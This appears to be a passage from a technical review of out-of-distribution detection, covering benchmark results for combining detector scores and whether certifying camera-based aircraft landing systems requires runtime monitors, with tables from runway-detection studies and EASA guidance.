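The version of the copula method that performed best with more than two detectors treats their scores as independent. It rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the results.

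Testing every combination of the 28 detectors would take too long, so the researchers used three search strategies. The first tested all 378 pairs. The second, sensitivity analysis, tested 1,000 random sets of up to four detectors and estimated which detectors appeared most often in the best sets. The third, beam search, started with the best single detectors and added others one at a time, keeping only the most promising sets at each step.

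Four ways of combining detectors and three ways of searching gave twelve results for each benchmark. The table shows their range next to the result for the best single detector. The last column shows the results when the researchers used substitute OOD data to narrow down the choice. All figures are AUROC in percent.

| Benchmark | Best single detector | Twelve combinations | With substitute OOD data |
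|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 90.7 | 90.2–91.1 | 90.2–91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 93.3 | 95.6–96.8 | 93.1–96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.4 | 80.3–82.2 | 80.3–82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 86.6 | 88.0–90.7 | 82.4–89.2 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.8 | 83.8–88.3 | 83.8–86.9 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 93.0 | 94.2–95.8 | 91.2–94.0 |

The largest gains were 4.5 points on near-OOD data for ImageNet-200 and 4.1 points on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100. Of the 72 results, however, seven show no gain over the best single detector and five show a loss of up to half a point, so the paper's summary that every search strategy improves on that detector on every benchmark is overstated. Ten of these twelve results are on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, where neither the search over pairs nor beam search beat DKNN alone with any of the four combination methods.

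The main results also depend on information that a user would rarely have. The researchers fitted the combinations on ID data alone, but they chose which detectors to combine by testing them on half of each OOD dataset, then reported the AUROC on the other half. They made this choice separately for each benchmark. For CIFAR-10, beam search with copulas selected DKNN and Energy for near-OOD data, but DKNN, Gram and ViM for far-OOD data. A deployed monitor has to handle both, and its user can't know in advance which will occur. Identifying the best single detector also takes OOD data, though, so the comparison is not entirely one-sided.

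The version with substitute data is closer to real use. For ImageNet-200, for instance, the researchers shortlisted detector sets using images from the other 800 ImageNet classes. Much of the gain remained on near-OOD data, but seven of the twelve combinations did worse than the best single detector on far-OOD data. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, one combination lost 4.2 points. This version is still not fully blind, because the researchers used validation images from the real OOD datasets to make the final choice from each shortlist.

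### Whether the gains carry over to new OOD data

Choosing detectors on one half of a dataset and testing them on the other half prevents the procedure from memorising individual images, but the choice may still suit only that dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect by fitting detectors on several OOD datasets and testing them on one they had left out entirely. They cite DEEL's work on combining scores as part of this line of research, but tested their own combinations. The table shows their AUROC in percent, averaged over 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs for CIFAR-100.

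| What they fitted using OOD data | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant, set on a validation dataset | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Weights for 13 measures of class distance | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Weights for all the features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

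Most of the apparent gain disappeared on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the detector with the best result in the usual test did six points worse on new data than the detector that had used no OOD data. Setting a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as OpenOOD allows, did not worsen the results.

DEEL's method is probably affected less than the worst of these cases. It uses OOD data only to choose among existing detectors, which leaves far less room to adapt to one dataset than fitting a weight for every feature. Lee and Kang also found that the gains shrank most when the input revealed which class an image was close to. Most of DEEL's 28 scores don't include that information. MLS, for example, returns the largest logit but not the class it belongs to.

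Still, some of the 4.1-point gain on CIFAR-100 may not carry over, since Lee and Kang found larger losses there than on ImageNet. Other researchers have continued to report gains from combining detectors, for example in the 2025 conference poster *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. To find out how much of DEEL's gain is real, someone would have to repeat the search with each OOD dataset left out in turn.

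## Whether certifying aircraft systems requires such detection

Before a certified system enters service, its manufacturer has to convince an authority that it is safe. The argument that such systems need OOD detection has four premises:

1. Test results hold only for the conditions that the tests covered.
2. Inputs from other conditions will occur in flight.
3. A monitor can recognise those inputs.
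4. Rejecting them leaves the aircraft with a safe fallback, and the system still works often enough to be useful.

Someone has to deal with any inputs that the test results don't cover. A detector can do this only if it can find those inputs and the aircraft can do without the answers it rejects.

### The case for checking inputs

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out the statistical basis of the argument. Their work comes from a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software with machine learning. They start from a bound on a trained network's error:

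average error in operation < average error in development + ε

The margin ε shrinks as the development dataset grows, but the bound assumes that the development and in-flight images are independent samples from the same operating conditions, in the same proportions. Cima and colleagues therefore treat checking the incoming data as a prerequisite for any performance guarantee. DEEL's certification workgroup published a white paper on machine learning in certified systems in 2021. Cima and colleagues describe its findings as compatible with those of an earlier project by EASA and Daedalean.

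A change in conditions can greatly increase a neural network's error, though it doesn't always. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports results for small networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway centreline. Researchers from GE Aerospace and GE Vernova wrote the report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it is not FAA policy. A network trained only on simulated afternoon images had a squared error of 3.3 on new afternoon images, 3.3 under an overcast sky and 68.9 at night. Tests on afternoon images alone would not have revealed the larger error at night.

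Untested inputs are also almost certain to turn up. Paul and colleagues expect the operating conditions of most such systems to be practically unbounded. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft-detection network that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images had included a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a part with a similar triangular shape.

A runway missing from the training data is not necessarily a problem, though. In flight tests, Daedalean's landing system identified runways both in and outside its training data, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*.

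### EASA's rules and the industry standard in late 2026

Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, read the available guidance as requiring supervision of the environmental conditions during operation and a check that they match the training distribution. That guidance is still provisional. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and described its objectives as usable but not definitive. But EASA can refer to these objectives in an individual certification project, so an applicant may have to meet one before any general rule exists.

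The general rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act with a Notice of Proposed Amendment that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that operate with no human present.

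In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommended asking applicants for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It also suggested asking how they will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A manufacturer could answer that question by proposing to analyse recorded flights, without an onboard detector that checks every image.

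In parallel, EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, are jointly writing an industry standard under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

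### ODD, OOD and OMS on a landing approach

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions that engineers specify for a system. Dario and colleagues specify one for a network that finds the runway in a camera image: clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside an "approach cone". The cone covers distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, lateral angles of up to 4° on either side, and limited ranges of descent angle, roll, pitch and yaw. An approach can cause different kinds of problems for the network, and each kind requires a different check.

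| Problem | Landing example | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | The aircraft approaches at a lateral angle of 6° | Position and attitude sensors |
| OOD | A desert runway appears inside the cone, but all the training runways lay among green fields | The image itself |
| OMS | The image is ordinary, but the network puts the runway in the wrong place | The network's features or outputs |

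The categories can overlap, but an input in one is not necessarily in another. If the network finds the desert runway correctly, for example, the image is OOD but not OMS. To give each monitor a separate task, Dario and colleagues use OOD only for unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD.

Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic training images in LARD against the approach cone and found only 7,868, or 64%, inside it. An OOD detector fitted to the whole set would classify the other 4,344 as in-distribution and could accept similar images in flight. The researchers removed these images before training their network. Even so, an image taken at 4.5° probably looks much like one taken at 3.5°, so an image-based detector is a poor way to enforce the limit.

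Comparing measured angles with fixed limits is much simpler, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors that use such rules. They suggest getting the aircraft's position from a GPS-like sensor. This could be a problem for a system like Daedalean's, which AVweb describes as a backup for GPS, because the monitor could lose its position data just when the pilot needs the camera.

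### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a runtime monitor should catch wrong answers, and that an unfamiliar input is a poor sign of a wrong answer. To test this, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known labels to reject every OOD image and accept every ID image, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

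The researchers tested two network designs on three ID datasets, each paired with nine OOD datasets, for a total of 54 cases. Three of the nine OOD datasets contained new kinds of objects, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to fool a network. In the 18 cases with new objects, even the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, and all the errors it missed were on ID images.

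The perfect detector missed more errors in the other cases and also rejected many correct answers. One network correctly classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness, so a detector that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded mostly correct answers.

The 7% figure depends on how common OOD images are in the test. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of familiar images wrong and, inevitably, every image of a new object. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector misses 600 of 10,600 errors, or about 6%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 of new objects, it misses 600 of 700, or 86%. In an aircraft that rarely encounters new objects, most errors would be on familiar images, which an OOD detector is meant to accept.

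Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, five of which use methods that OODEEL also offers. The monitors ranked differently on OOD detection than on catching errors. Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the ranges recorded in training, was clearly best at catching errors but did not lead at OOD detection. An engineer therefore can't use a benchmark such as OpenOOD to determine which monitor will catch the most errors. The researchers improved a simple version of Outside-the-Box by fitting it only to correctly classified training images, as OODEEL's SHE already does. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

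These results count against using an OOD detector to catch errors in general, but the detector has a narrower task in Cima and colleagues' argument. The tests already measure how often the network fails on familiar images, and the safety assessment has to show that the aircraft can tolerate those failures. The detector only has to reject images to which the test results do not apply.

Even this narrower task is difficult. It requires a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images, which Guérin and colleagues point out has no clear definition. The error bound also depends on the proportions of different kinds of images, which a detector cannot measure from a single image. Suppose a network fails on 1% of sunny images and 6% of overcast ones. If 10% of the test images are overcast, the measured error rate is 1.5%. For an airline that lands under cloud 90% of the time, the rate would be 5.5%,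 even though a detector should accept all of those images.

An engineer could notice such a shift by comparing many flights with the development data. Cima and colleagues suggest comparing simple measurements, such as brightness and contrast. If the measurements have a different distribution, so do the images, but two sets of images can match in brightness and contrast and still show different things.

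Dario and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, would class OODEEL's methods as OMS monitors because these methods use the network's features or outputs. In their scheme, an OOD monitor uses only the input and any accompanying data. The group makes this distinction because a high score from a detector that uses features or outputs may mean either that the image is unfamiliar or that the network has made an error on a familiar one.

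Guérin and colleagues had instead treated OOD and OMS as two ways of evaluating the same detectors. That view seems more useful, because MLS computes the same number under either name. The choice does affect what evidence a manufacturer needs. For example, a manufacturer presenting ViM as an OMS monitor would have to rely on results like those from EuroSAT, where ViM caught about a third of the errors. A conformal guarantee would not show that ViM catches enough errors, since it limits only false alarms on familiar images.

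### What rejecting images costs

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors, one of each kind, on runway detection. None was an OODEEL method, so the results do not measure how well the library's methods would perform.

- **ODD monitor.** It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone.
- **OOD monitor.** It measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
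- **OMS monitor.** It checks whether the network's internal values for a detection lie within ranges recorded from correct detections.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the network had seen in training. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not closely match it. The two middle columns of the table give percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong.

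| Monitors | Undetected errors | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and OMS | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The three monitors together cut undetected errors almost by half, from 20.2% to 10.5% of images. But they also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of images, or about 39% of the network's correct answers. The monitors rejected 40.8% of images in total, and rejecting that many at random would have reduced undetected errors to about 12%, so most of the improvement came from using fewer answers. Of the answers that passed all three monitors, 17.7% were still wrong, and leaving out the OOD monitor made practically no difference to that rate.

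In a second test, the researchers corrupted the images with noise, blur, fog or extra brightness, changes their OOD monitor is supposed to detect. Under mild Gaussian noise (random variation in the pixels), the network failed on 31.9% of images. The monitor caught practically all of these failures, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images, more than two-thirds of which the network had handled correctly. Under medium "frosted" blur, the network failed on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of these failures.

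The OMS monitor did worse on noise. At the highest noise level, the network failed on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught only about 6% of these failures. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. OODEEL's detectors use the same kind of values, so they may share this weakness, but this would need to be tested.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a brief disturbance, but slight noise from an ageing camera could affect every image until someone replaced the camera.

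How serious it is to lose the system's output depends on what else can do its job. A pilot who uses the camera system as an aid can ignore it and look out of the window. Paul and colleagues consider a harder case, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. It has three cameras, each with its own neural network and an input filter that blocks images unlike the training data. The researchers classify losing data from all three as catastrophic, the same category as misleading data. Since all three cameras face the same runway and weather, an unfamiliar scene could well make all three filters reject their images at once.

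Cima and colleagues have doubts about fallbacks too. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but a runway may not be a safe place to do so. They add that if a monitor has to be very complex, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the network instead. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, without ensuring that the network works as intended.

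They still call OOD detection essential, but they do not want manufacturers to use a monitor to justify a less reliable network. They propose a high assurance level for the network, its tracking software and the OOD detector together. The detector's code would then need rigorous checking, and a fault like the one that lets OODEEL's entropy score become "not a number" could hinder approval.

The main reply to these objections is that no single monitor has to catch everything. In the runway test, the three monitors caught errors on 4.6%, 4.1% and 4.0% of images individually and on 9.7% together, so they mostly caught different errors. The ODD monitor, for example, could not have detected the corrupted images, because the aircraft's position and attitude had not changed.

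OOD detection may also be more valuable over a whole approach than in tests on separate images. Cima and colleagues explain that tracking software can smooth out isolated errors, but a network working in conditions with little training data is likely to fail on consecutive frames. A detector that caught these runs could be worth having even if it missed most isolated errors. Dario and colleagues judged each image separately, so their results cannot confirm this benefit. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many usable answers for safety-critical systems.
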